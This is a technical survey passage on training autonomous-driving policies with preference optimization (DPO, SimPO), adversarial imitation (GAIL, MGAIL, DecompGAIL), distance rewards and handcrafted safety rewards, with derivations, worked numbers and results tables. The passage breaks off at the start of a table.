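Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which came from work on language models, starts with an assumption about how people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, every trajectory $y$ in a situation $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

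Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The older recipe fits a reward network to many such choices, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which in driving is usually the behaviour clone that this stage starts from. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

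Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single supervised step can replace both. For a given reward, define the policy

$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective above equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi_r$. The best policy therefore takes the clone's probability for each trajectory and scales it up or down according to the reward. Solving for the reward gives

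$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible trajectories and often too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$ and maximising the probability of the observed choices leads to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big),\qquad g_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$$

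Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the preferred and the rejected trajectory have become since training began.

DPO therefore still has a reward. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta g_i$ an implicit reward, and training fits it to the choices as it would fit a separate reward network. No engineer has to write this reward, so when humans label the pairs, DPO belongs with the methods that learn a reward from human judgements. When a handcrafted score labels the pairs, training fits the implicit reward to that score's ranking.

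### One pair in numbers

Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van while another car approaches from the front. The clone gives waiting a probability of 20% and pulling out 40%, and a rater prefers waiting. Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$. Some updates later, waiting has a probability of 30% and pulling out 20%. With $\beta=1$,

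$$\log\frac{0.30}{0.20}-\log\frac{0.20}{0.40}=\log 3=1.10,\qquad \sigma(1.10)=0.75,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log 0.75=0.29$$

The driving methods below that state a value for $\beta$ use 0.1. At that value, the same tripling of the odds of waiting against pulling out lowers the loss only to 0.64. To lower it to 0.29, the odds would have to rise by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, instead of 3. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move a long way from the clone.

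*SimPO* (2024) describes a variant without a reference policy. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens, and the preferred output must win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w-m_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad m_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average, and the number of tokens $|y_i|$ is 1 if the policy picks a whole trajectory from a list. The variant matters if, for example, training raises the probability of waiting from 20% to 30% and lowers that of pulling out from 40% to 35%. DPO's implicit reward is then higher for waiting, because waiting is more likely than it was under the clone and pulling out is less likely, but a car that executes its most likely trajectory still pulls out. SimPO's reward depends on the probabilities themselves, so it still wrongly ranks pulling out higher, and training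 continues to correct this. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), DPO often leaves such a mismatch between the reward ranking and what the model is likely to output.

### Pairs for states that the policy never caused

The formulas do not specify where the situation $x$ comes from. If $x$ comes from recorded drives, the loss averages over the states the expert visited, as in behaviour cloning.

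For the drifting car, a rater might look at a recorded frame with the car in the lane centre and prefer a plan that stays there to one that points half a degree to the right. Training on this pair makes the first slip less likely. But the preference data, like the steady driver's logs, don't show how to recover after a slip, because no pair starts from the displaced car.

Even when the policy generates both candidate trajectories, they still start from a state the human driver reached. Some papers call these candidates rollouts, but no car or simulator executes them, so the policy never sees what would come next. Comparisons can teach recovery only if $x$ comes from closed-loop runs in which the policy's errors have already moved the car.

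Yang and colleagues observe that driving methods of this type differ mainly in how they build their preference pairs. The source of the preference largely determines which states the pairs can cover.

### An expert's takeover as a preference

TakeAD, which Liu and colleagues published in December 2025, takes its preference pairs from the policy's own driving. The policy drives CARLA's training routes while the rule-based expert PDM-Lite computes its own commands in the background. The expert takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision, or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. In each recorded state, the expert's action is labelled as preferred and the policy's currently most probable action as rejected.

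Each round has two training stages. The first, DAgger, makes one pass of imitation over the original demonstrations and all takeovers so far. The second, SimPO, makes ten passes over only the newest takeovers, about 5,800 to 8,600 samples. It compares the expert's action with the policy's most likely action. Once these are the same, their difference is zero and the sample no longer changes the weights.

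Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately on Bench2Drive. The three middle rows of the table appear to come from a single round:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| DAgger | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| SimPO | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| DAgger, then SimPO | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| DAgger, then SimPO, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Liu and colleagues say combining imitation with SimPO helps because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Imitation makes the expert's action more likely without specifically suppressing the bad one, while SimPO can do little if the policy can't yet produce a sensible response to the emergency. The results fit this explanation, but adding SimPO to DAgger raises the success rate by only 5 percentage points, and chance alone typically shifts each rate by about 3. SimPO also made ten passes over takeovers alone,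 while DAgger made one pass over takeovers mixed with ordinary driving. Part of SimPO's advantage may therefore come from training on the difficult moments more often. Ten passes of plain imitation on the takeovers alone would have separated the two explanations.

The four rounds together clearly improved closed-loop driving. In a second CARLA test, which had hidden hazards and was not used in training, the average driving score rose from 68.17 to 76.67. But the open-loop error on Bench2Drive rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so anyone looking only at that number would have concluded that the training did harm.

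TakeAD's driving score is low in absolute terms. SimLingo, the starting point for two of the correction methods described earlier, scored about 85 before any corrections. TakeAD stopped improving after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a base model that detects traffic lights but not their colour. The car also depends on a rule that presses the throttle for a second if it has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Adding this rule before any training on takeovers raised the driving score by 5.5 points, more than half of what the four rounds later added.

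The takeover conditions also miss small errors. The car that has drifted 20 cm needs a steering correction far below the threshold of 0.2 and isn't about to hit anything, so the expert would not step in. As with human takeovers, the pairs start only after the error has grown.

TakeAD doesn't use a numerical score to trigger takeovers or label pairs, but Liu and colleagues used rewards indirectly in two ways. They collected takeovers only in scenario types where the policy's average driving score was below 60, and they trained the base policy on demonstrations from Think2Drive, which had learned by reinforcement learning. Neither is essential to the method, since a team could use other demonstrations and collect takeovers on every route.

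### Ratings from people

In language modelling, preferences usually come from people, but public human preference data are rare in driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recorded Waymo segments of unusual events, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. Their selection process kept about 0.03% of all driving. At a critical moment, expert raters scored each of three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three had to score above 6.

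The marks can reward driving that simpler measures penalise. Displacement error penalises any departure from the recorded path, though other paths may also be reasonable. The PDM Score heavily penalises leaving the drivable area, even if the car puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash. It also requires the positions and movements of all obstacles, which are hard to annotate for a flock of birds, for example.

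Waymo published marks only for the 479 validation segments and intended them for evaluating models. With one rated moment per segment, they yield at most 1,437 pairs. A mark out of 10 is also a numerical score of driving, even though it comes from a person's judgement rather than an engineer's formula. Asking raters only which trajectory is better would be closer to reward-free. With either method, the raters judge moments from a fleet's logs, some of which were recorded during autonomous driving, but none under the policy that a later team wants to train.

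### A language model as the rater

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can label far more pairs than people can. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to label pairs, without training it on driving, and the car doesn't need Gemini on the road. A smaller motion model generates 12 trajectories for a recorded scene. Gemini receives the camera images, the speed, the route command and a top-down drawing of each trajectory. It answers a fixed series of questions about the road, the other road users and possible risks, then picks one trajectory. Pairing that trajectory with each of the others gives 11 pairs, and training averages the DPO loss over them.

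The labels were only slightly better than the motion model's own choices. On the raters' ten-point scale, Gemini's picks averaged 7.30 and the motion model's most likely trajectories 7.23. Taking the trajectory in the middle of the 12 scored 7.29. Gemini's picks were closer to the trajectory that people had rated highest, with an average error of 2.95 metres instead of 3.19. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues point out that the rater score hardly changes once a plan is close enough to a rated trajectory, so such improvements can have little effect on it.

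Their ablation compares preference training alone with imitation of the highest-rated human trajectory and with combinations of the two:

| Training after the base model | Rater score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Generated pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and generated pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

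With generated pairs alone, the rater score rose slightly while the error grew by 22%. Imitation accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87-point total improvement in rater score. Generated pairs led to the higher rater score and human pairs to the lower error, so the choice between them depends on the measure.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons were more varied and informative than people's, but the experiment doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than a person does. A scene has up to 11 generated pairs and only three human ones, and the generated pairs compare the model's own proposals. Giving the motion model Gemini's recommended manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", as an input is much simpler and did almost as well, with a rater score of 8.06 and an error of 2.72 metres. But it needs Gemini while driving, which is a practical reason to prefer pairs.

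All of these figures are open loop. No simulator or car executed the plans, so the experiment can't show whether the higher rater score would persist once the policy's own errors compounded.

### When a scoring formula chooses the winner

DriveDPO uses the PDM Score to label trajectories. Its policy assigns probabilities to 8,192 fixed trajectories. Before any preference training, Shang and colleagues score all of them for each recorded scene with NAVSIM's scoring program. They then train the policy towards a target distribution that combines the score with closeness to the human's path, weighting the score ten times as heavily.

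For the DPO stage, the policy samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest combined value becomes the winner. As the loser, Shang and colleagues choose the trajectory closest to the human's among those with a PDM Score below 0.3, because a random bad trajectory would be too easy to reject. A typical loser would follow the human's path around a parked car but clip the car's mirror. Such a pair directly targets the weakness of imitation, because the losing plan is close to the human's but its outcome is unacceptable.

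On NAVSIM, imitation alone scored 82.5. Adding the handcrafted PDM Score to the first training stage raised this by 6.3 points to 88.8. The preference stage then added up to 1.2 points, with DPO reaching 89.3 on pairs of the best and worst trajectories and 90.0 on the harder pairs. Since the labels and the test use the same formula, these gains mainly show that training on a score can raise that score. Shang and colleagues list the reliance on a fixed, weighted metric as a limitation.

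A multi-objective variant splits the score into its parts. In *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement*, Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) sample 128 trajectories per scene and take the five best as winners. They look for separate losers for each of four faults: collisions, leaving the road, slow progress and short time to collision. The loser for time to collision stays on the road and hits nothing but passes too close. A single overall score would not distinguish for the policy which of these faults made a plan lose.

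This raised the NAVSIM score from 86.8 to 89.8. Ordinary DPO with one pair per scene came within about 0.2 points of that, so nearly all of the gain came from training on score-labelled pairs, regardless of how the losing trajectories were designed. The gain is larger than DriveDPO's, probably because this policy had until then learned only from human driving, while DriveDPO's had already learned from the PDM Score.

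Pairs aren't necessary when a formula labels the trajectories. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two reward thresholds to sort individual trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones. Training on both these labels and the reward itself raised the NAVSIM score of their method, EMPlan, from 88.3 to 89.6. The handcrafted reward is therefore in the loss as well as in the labels.

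Turning scores into pairs also discards the size of the gap between them. A trajectory that scores 0.95 is labelled the winner whether the other scores 0.29 or 0. Training on pairs is simpler than reinforcement learning, but every label still depends on the engineers' definition of good driving.

### Which results involve the policy's own errors

Of these methods, only TakeAD takes its preferences from states that the policy's closed-loop driving led to:

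| Method | Source of the preference | States in the training data for this stage | Closed-loop evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Rule-based expert | The policy's own drives, after a takeover | Driving score up from 61.8 to 71.4, together with DAgger |
| VL-DPO | Gemini | Recorded drives | None |
| DriveDPO | PDM Score and closeness to the human | Recorded drives | Driving score of 62.0, with no version without DPO |
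| Multi-objective DPO | Parts of the PDM Score | Recorded drives | None |
| EMPlan | Rule-based reward | Recorded drives | None |

DriveDPO scored 62.0 on Bench2Drive and completed 30.6% of routes successfully. Shang and colleagues compare it with other systems, including one that scored 59.9 and completed 30.0%, but not with their own policy before DPO. The result therefore doesn't show whether the preference stage helped in closed loop.

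The PDM Score takes some consequences into account, because it simulates the car following the plan for four seconds. A policy trained on such labels may therefore avoid plans that soon end in a collision. Pairs for recorded states can make slips rarer, which is useful, but they contain no examples of recovery. In the one-minute example from the theory, being able to recover from slips helped far more than halving their rate.

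This argument rests on how the methods work, because none of the papers compares the two sources of states. A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one on pairs from recorded states and the other on an equal number of pairs from the policy's own rollouts. The same labeller would label both sets, and both copies would be measured in closed loop. TakeAD comes closest, but all its pairs come from the policy's own drives, so it can't show how much the source of the states matters.

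### How preference training goes wrong

DPO's loss uses only which of two trajectories is preferred, not by how much. At the start of training, it therefore gives the same weight to two plans that differ by 5 cm on an empty road as to a pair in which the loser hits a pedestrian, although the model learns nothing useful from ranking the first pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists this failure to account for how distinguishable two outputs are as a key limitation. VL-DPO is susceptible to it because it treats all 11 unchosen trajectories as worse, including any that are equally good.

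Pairs of similar trajectories are still useful if the two differ in something important. DriveDPO's results improved when the loser was close to the human's path or to the winner, because the labeller had checked that the loser was unsafe. Without such a check, similarity can be harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that in some language models, training on two answers with similar meanings often raised the probability of an answer with the opposite meaning.

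Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of people would wait behind the van and 40% would pull out. The best fit is an implicit reward difference of log 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy reaches it by multiplying the odds of waiting by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a modest majority becomes a near-certain decision. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart. Zhao and colleagues warn that automatic labels can also give wrong preferences when objects or road edges are detected incorrectly.

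The loss can also fall while the preferred trajectory becomes less likely. In the van example, suppose the probability of waiting drops from 20% to 10% and the probability of pulling out drops from 40% to 5%. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.22, lower than the 0.29 reached when waiting became more likely. The other trajectories, which nobody compared, now share 85% of the probability instead of 40%. They may include a sensible slow approach or a swerve onto the pavement.

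*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers in language models dropped sharply after DPO, on test data as well. *Unintentional Unalignment* observed the same pattern even when each answer was a single token, which resembles a policy that picks one trajectory from a list. This could also explain why VL-DPO has a larger displacement error without imitation, but Xu, Jerfel and colleagues don't report how the probabilities changed.

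The usual protection is to add an imitation term, which directly raises the probability of good trajectories. In the predictive method for human takeovers described earlier, the preference term nearly always failed without behaviour cloning. This is the clearest evidence from closed-loop driving that comparisons work better when added to imitation than when they replace it.

Even so, the policy can drift from what it learned before. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe preference training alone as prone to instability and drift. DriveDPO's loss already includes a reference policy, but Shang and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty and continued the first-stage training alongside DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, which gives the model more freedom to collapse or drift, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). TakeAD limits this risk by using a low learning rate and returning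 to the original demonstrations in every round.

When the pairs come from takeovers, the reference policy would be the one that has just driven the car into trouble. Keeping the trained policy close to it in those states preserves the behaviour that the expert had to correct.

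## Can a reward be learned from demonstrations instead of written by hand?

DPO's implicit reward comes from comparisons between plans, and most driving papers compare plans only for recorded states. A reward can also be learned from demonstrations. The policy then trains on that reward in closed loop, including in unlabelled states that its own errors lead to. This training isn't strictly reward-free, but engineers no longer have to decide how to weigh progress against collisions.

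### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert drives well under some unknown reward and searches for that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the search in terms of a cost $c$, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

$$\max_{c}\ \Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]-H(\pi)\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c(s,a)]$$

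The inner minimum finds the policy $\pi$ that does best under a candidate cost. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and subtracting it favours more varied actions. The outer maximum selects the cost under which the expert $\pi^*$ compares best with that policy. A final run of reinforcement learning trains the driving policy on the selected cost. The search takes a lot of computation because each new candidate cost requires another round of reinforcement learning.

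Inferring a reward from demonstrations also has no unique answer. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who stops at every red light may want to avoid the crossing traffic or a fine. Both motives fit the logs, but they would lead to different actions when an ambulance behind needs the car to edge over the line. The usual way to choose is the maximum-entropy principle, which picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely while otherwise leaving behaviour as random as possible. This makes the choice mathematically well defined, but it doesn't establish which motive the driver had. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a recovered reward may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities.

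Older methods narrowed the search by building the cost function from a few features, such as speed or distance to the lane centre. Ho and Ermon note that these methods generally fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone designs the features very carefully, so engineers were still designing much of the reward.

### Matching where the expert goes

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) skips the separate search for a cost. Ho and Ermon's argument rests on the occupancy measure,

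$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 at steps where the car is in state $s$ and the policy takes action $a$, and 0 otherwise. The sum measures how often this happens when the policy drives, with later steps counting for less. Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the cost, followed by reinforcement learning, returns a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's, so one can aim for that match directly.

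An exact match would be a poor target in practice, because most possible states are missing from any finite set of logs and the policy would have to avoid them all. GAIL instead reduces a smoother measure of the difference. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as $D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi^*})-\lambda H(\pi)$, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy $H(\pi)$.

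A second network, the discriminator $D$, supplies the training signal:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Train $D$ to output values near 1 for the expert's state-action pairs and near 0 for the policy's.
3. Give the policy a reward of $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ at each step.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, then repeat.

For one pair, step 2 maximises $\rho_{\pi^*}\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$, and the best output is

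$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Suppose the policy spends 6% of its time drifting at 20 to 40 cm from the lane centre, and the expert spends 2% there. The discriminator's output is 0.25, and the reward is 0.29. In states that both visit equally often, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. Steering back to the centre therefore earns more reward over the following seconds, and reinforcement learning can find that action by trial and error even if no log contains it.

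GAIL addresses compounding error directly because its reward, unlike the cloning loss, changes when the car ends up in states that the expert rarely visits. In Spencer and colleagues' theory, $C$ is the ratio between the policy's visits to a state and the expert's. GAIL trains the policy to bring the two closer, which cloning does not do. But GAIL requires the policy to drive during training, in a simulator good enough for its mistakes to have realistic consequences.

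### Adversarial imitation at Waymo

Waymo ran the first large test on city driving. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) used 10 million ten-second segments from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A search program chose a route on a lane map. A policy then took the route, the map and the detected road users as input and drove along the route.

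Ordinary GAIL learns slowly because it must estimate from noisy trials which actions raised the reward. Bronstein and colleagues used a model-based version, MGAIL, with a very simple simulator in which each action is the change in the car's state, $s'=s+a$. They could then calculate how an early action affects the discriminator's output many steps later. Yadav and colleagues later argued against this kind of calculation when the target is a recorded trajectory. The simulator also lets the car move in ways no real car can, so a separate controller would have to follow the plan on the road.

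The table shows the policies that received a route. In the first two columns, they received the recorded route, and other vehicles replay their logs. The last column comes from 4,406 busier scenes with a new route, where the nearest eight road users react.

| Training | Success | Collisions | Collisions on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 94.2% | 4.60% | 17.2% |
| MGAIL | 97.5% | 1.20% | 9.5% |
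| MGAIL and behaviour cloning | 98.2% | 0.77% | 7.3% |
| Recorded expert | 98.6% | 0.05% | not applicable |

Adding the closed-loop signal cut collisions by about three quarters, and training used no driving score. Keeping an imitation loss alongside that signal helped further, as it did with preference training.

Bronstein and colleagues describe the best policy's aggregate performance as similar to the expert's, and the success rates support that, but the policy collided 15 times as often. The expert's "failures" were mostly departures from the planned route, while a larger share of the policy's were collisions. The policy collided in 0.77% of ten-second segments, or roughly once every 22 minutes. Replayed vehicles that couldn't brake may have caused some of these collisions, since the test counted every contact.

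### Penalties for other cars' mistakes

GAIL becomes less stable when one policy controls many road users at once. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced much of this instability to the discriminator's input, which includes interactions between a car's neighbours that are irrelevant to how that car drives. If a simulated car drives normally while two cars nearby collide, the discriminator gives the whole scene a low score, because real logs hardly ever contain such a collision. The car that did nothing wrong then gets a low reward. The number of these irrelevant interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours.

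They address this by restricting the discriminator's input. One part of the discriminator compares a car's motion with the map, and another compares it with one neighbour at a time, so neither receives information about how two neighbours interact. The reward adds the results and weights a neighbour $d$ metres away by $10\,e^{-d/2.5}$, so a car 5 metres away counts about 400 times as much as one 20 metres away. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it doesn't improve its own realism by disrupting theirs.

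Guo and colleagues started from a cloned traffic model and tested on the same number of WOSAC validation scenes, 880, as the CAT-K experiments:

| Adversarial fine-tuning | Realism score | Collision realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| Standard discriminator | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| Standard discriminator with the best stabilising penalty | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL, all neighbours weighted equally | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
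| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

Ordinary adversarial training made the cloned model worse. The usual stabilising penalties, which limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change, recovered only part of the lost performance. The new discriminator beat the cloned model only after it gave closer neighbours more weight. Although the network learns the reward, engineers still decide what the reward can depend on, and here that decision determined whether adversarial training helped.

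DecompGAIL led the contest's September 2025 leaderboard with a test-set score of 0.7864. The cloned model SMART-tiny scored 0.7814. Supervised fine-tuning on the log with CAT-K raised that to 0.7846 without any reward, which is about two thirds of the improvement from SMART-tiny to DecompGAIL.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues doubt that such methods carry over from traffic simulation to camera-based driving, because that task usually lacks a well-defined reward and reinforcement learning needs too many computationally intensive simulations. The first objection is weaker against DecompGAIL, which learns its reward, but the second applies fully because DecompGAIL generates new rollouts at every training step. If the expert's images come from real cameras and the policy's from a renderer, a discriminator can also tell them apart by small rendering flaws alone, however well the car drives. Re-rendering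 the expert's drives would remove that particular clue.

### A distance in place of a discriminator

DriveMLP, the small nuPlan policy whose scores appeared in the discussion of the theory, avoids the discriminator altogether. Canevaro and colleagues reward the policy for staying close to the recorded driver's position and speed:

$$r_t=0.7\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\Big)+0.3\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{4}\,\big|v_t-v_t^*\big|\Big)$$

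$\delta_t$ is the distance in metres between the car and the human's recorded position, $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved in that time step, and $v_t$ and $v_t^*$ are their speeds in metres per second. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. Dividing by $\kappa_t$ allows larger deviations at higher speeds. At ten steps per second, a car that matches the human's 15 metres per second but is 20 cm off the path receives a reward of 0.97 out of 1, while the same deviation at 2 metres per second receives 0.80.

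Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network in three ways that bear on this choice:

| Training | Log replay | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Distance reward | 90.38 | 86.51 |

The adversarial method, a relative of GAIL that also tries to recover a transferable reward, remained unstable even with two standard stabilising techniques. The 54-point gap between cloning and the distance reward is partly due to this small network's poor performance at cloning. Canevaro and colleagues also applied the distance reward to adapted versions of three stronger planners. In reactive traffic, PlanTF rose from 76.95 to 78.26, PLUTO from 78.11 to 83.41 and Diffusion Planner from 82.80 to 86.05. These gains of one to five points are probably a better guide than the 54-point gap to what the distance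 reward adds to a good imitation planner.

Its benefit for recovery is clearer. When the researchers added strong random noise to the steering and acceleration commands, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40, although half of its training samples were artificially perturbed.

A simpler alternative is SQIL, which Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed in 2019. It gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every step the policy takes a reward of 0, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on both. Canevaro and colleagues object that this binary signal doesn't measure how far the policy is from the expert. A step 20 cm from the human's path and one 3 metres away both get 0, whereas at 15 metres per second the distance reward gives them 0.97 and 0.66.

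The objection is plausible but overstated. SQIL's policy learns from estimated future reward, and a car that is 20 cm off can return to familiar states sooner than one that is 3 metres off. The estimates can therefore rank the smaller error as better, but only after enough trials. Canevaro and colleagues did not run SQIL, so their comparison has no experimental support from their own work.

The distance reward also ties the policy to a single recording, a disadvantage that SQIL and GAIL avoid. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car turned at a junction where the real one went straight on, and the discriminator lowered its score only slightly. A distance reward would have penalised every metre of that turn. Canevaro and colleagues say that their reward isn't well defined when other road users react during training, because the human's recorded path may then no longer make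 sense.

### Is a chosen distance free of reward design?

A reward that compares the car's position and speed with the human driver's is still designed by hand, but it leaves engineers fewer decisions to make. Canevaro and colleagues argue that the position and speed terms can't conflict the way progress and safety do, because both are highest when the car does exactly what the human did. The constants then affect only how quickly the reward falls as the car departs from the human's driving. Replacing them with simpler values lowered the score only from 86.51 to 85.87 in traffic that reacts to the car.

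The shape of the formula matters much more, and a person had to find one that works. When the penalty was the plain distance, without the exponential or the division by $\kappa_t$, the score fell to 47.58.

The shape also determines what the policy does once it can't match the human. The car that has fallen 10 metres behind a human driving at 15 metres per second earns 0.38 per second if it keeps that gap. If it instead drives 5 metres per second faster than the human, it earns less at first but catches up in two seconds and then earns 1 per second. With the discount factor of 0.7 per second used in training, catching up this way is worth about 2.2 in total, compared with about 1.3 for staying behind and 1.6 for catching up more gently, at 2 metres per second above the human's speed. The formula therefore favours speeding, for the same reason that the log was a bad target for this car. DriveMLP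 kept to speed limits as well as Diffusion Planner did in the main test with reacting traffic, so any such effect is too rare to show in the average.

The training also includes explicit judgements about driving. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or differs too much from the human's speed. Canevaro and colleagues present these rules as limits on where the log remains a valid guide. The rules also penalize bad driving, because a car that has been following the human perfectly loses up to 3.3 in discounted future reward when it crashes, on top of the penalty of 1. Removing the collision rule lowered the score in reacting traffic to 79.14, and removing the off-road rule lowered it to 78.67. TakeVLA's reward also combined distance to the expert with a collision penalty, and its benefit likewise depended on the collision penalty.

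### Events too rare to have a price

Explicit collision rules may be hard to avoid because careful drivers' demonstrations provide so little evidence about how large the penalty for a collision should be. Under the maximum-entropy principle, an extra penalty of $k$ makes an action $e^k$ times less likely. A collision penalty of 20 implies one crash in about 485 million opportunities, and a penalty of 30 implies one in 10 trillion. If the 8 million or so training segments in the Waymo study each contained one such opportunity and no crash, they would fit both penalties almost equally well. But if swerving onto an empty pavement has a penalty of 25, a car minimizing its total penalty would crash with a collision penalty of 20 and swerve with one of 30.

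A discriminator has a similar problem. If the logs contain neither emergency swerves nor crashes, it can distinguish both from the expert's driving, so it may give a skilful swerve no more reward than the crash the swerve prevented.

Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier on 145,000 simulated drives, 5,600 of which human labellers had marked as containing a realistic collision or close call, and used it to sort the test scenes by difficulty. Every policy did worse as difficulty rose. MGAIL's advantage over cloning was largest in the hardest scenes, so the learned signal does help there, but MGAIL still fell short of the expert. To improve performance in those scenes, they suggest safety constraints and reward shaping, or more training on selected difficult scenes.

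## What does a handcrafted reward add, and what does it cost?

Careful drivers' logs contain too few crashes to show how bad a crash is. Engineers can write that judgement down themselves, and they don't have to give up imitation to do so. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried this at Waymo, using ten-second segments of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy to maximise

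$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\,|\,s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward in closed loop, in a simulator where other road users repeat their logged movements and the policy receives a map and detected objects instead of images. The second term is behaviour cloning on the human logs $\mathcal{D}$, weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms train the policy in familiar states, but the reward provides most of the training signal in states the human drivers never reached.

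The reward covers safety only:

$$R=\min(d_c-1,\,0)+\mathrm{clip}(-1-d_e,\,-2,\,0)$$

Here $d_c$ is the gap in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_e$ is the distance from the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car gets −0.6 at the step where it passes 40 cm from a parked van. A car standing still in the middle of an empty lane gets 0, the highest possible value. Because the formula doesn't reward progress, the incentive to drive forward has to come from the imitation term.

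### Fewer failures where driving is hard

The table shows the share of segments in which the car hit something or left the road. MGAIL, the adversarial imitation method from the earlier Waymo study, trains in closed loop without a driving score.

| Training | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | Unselected scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
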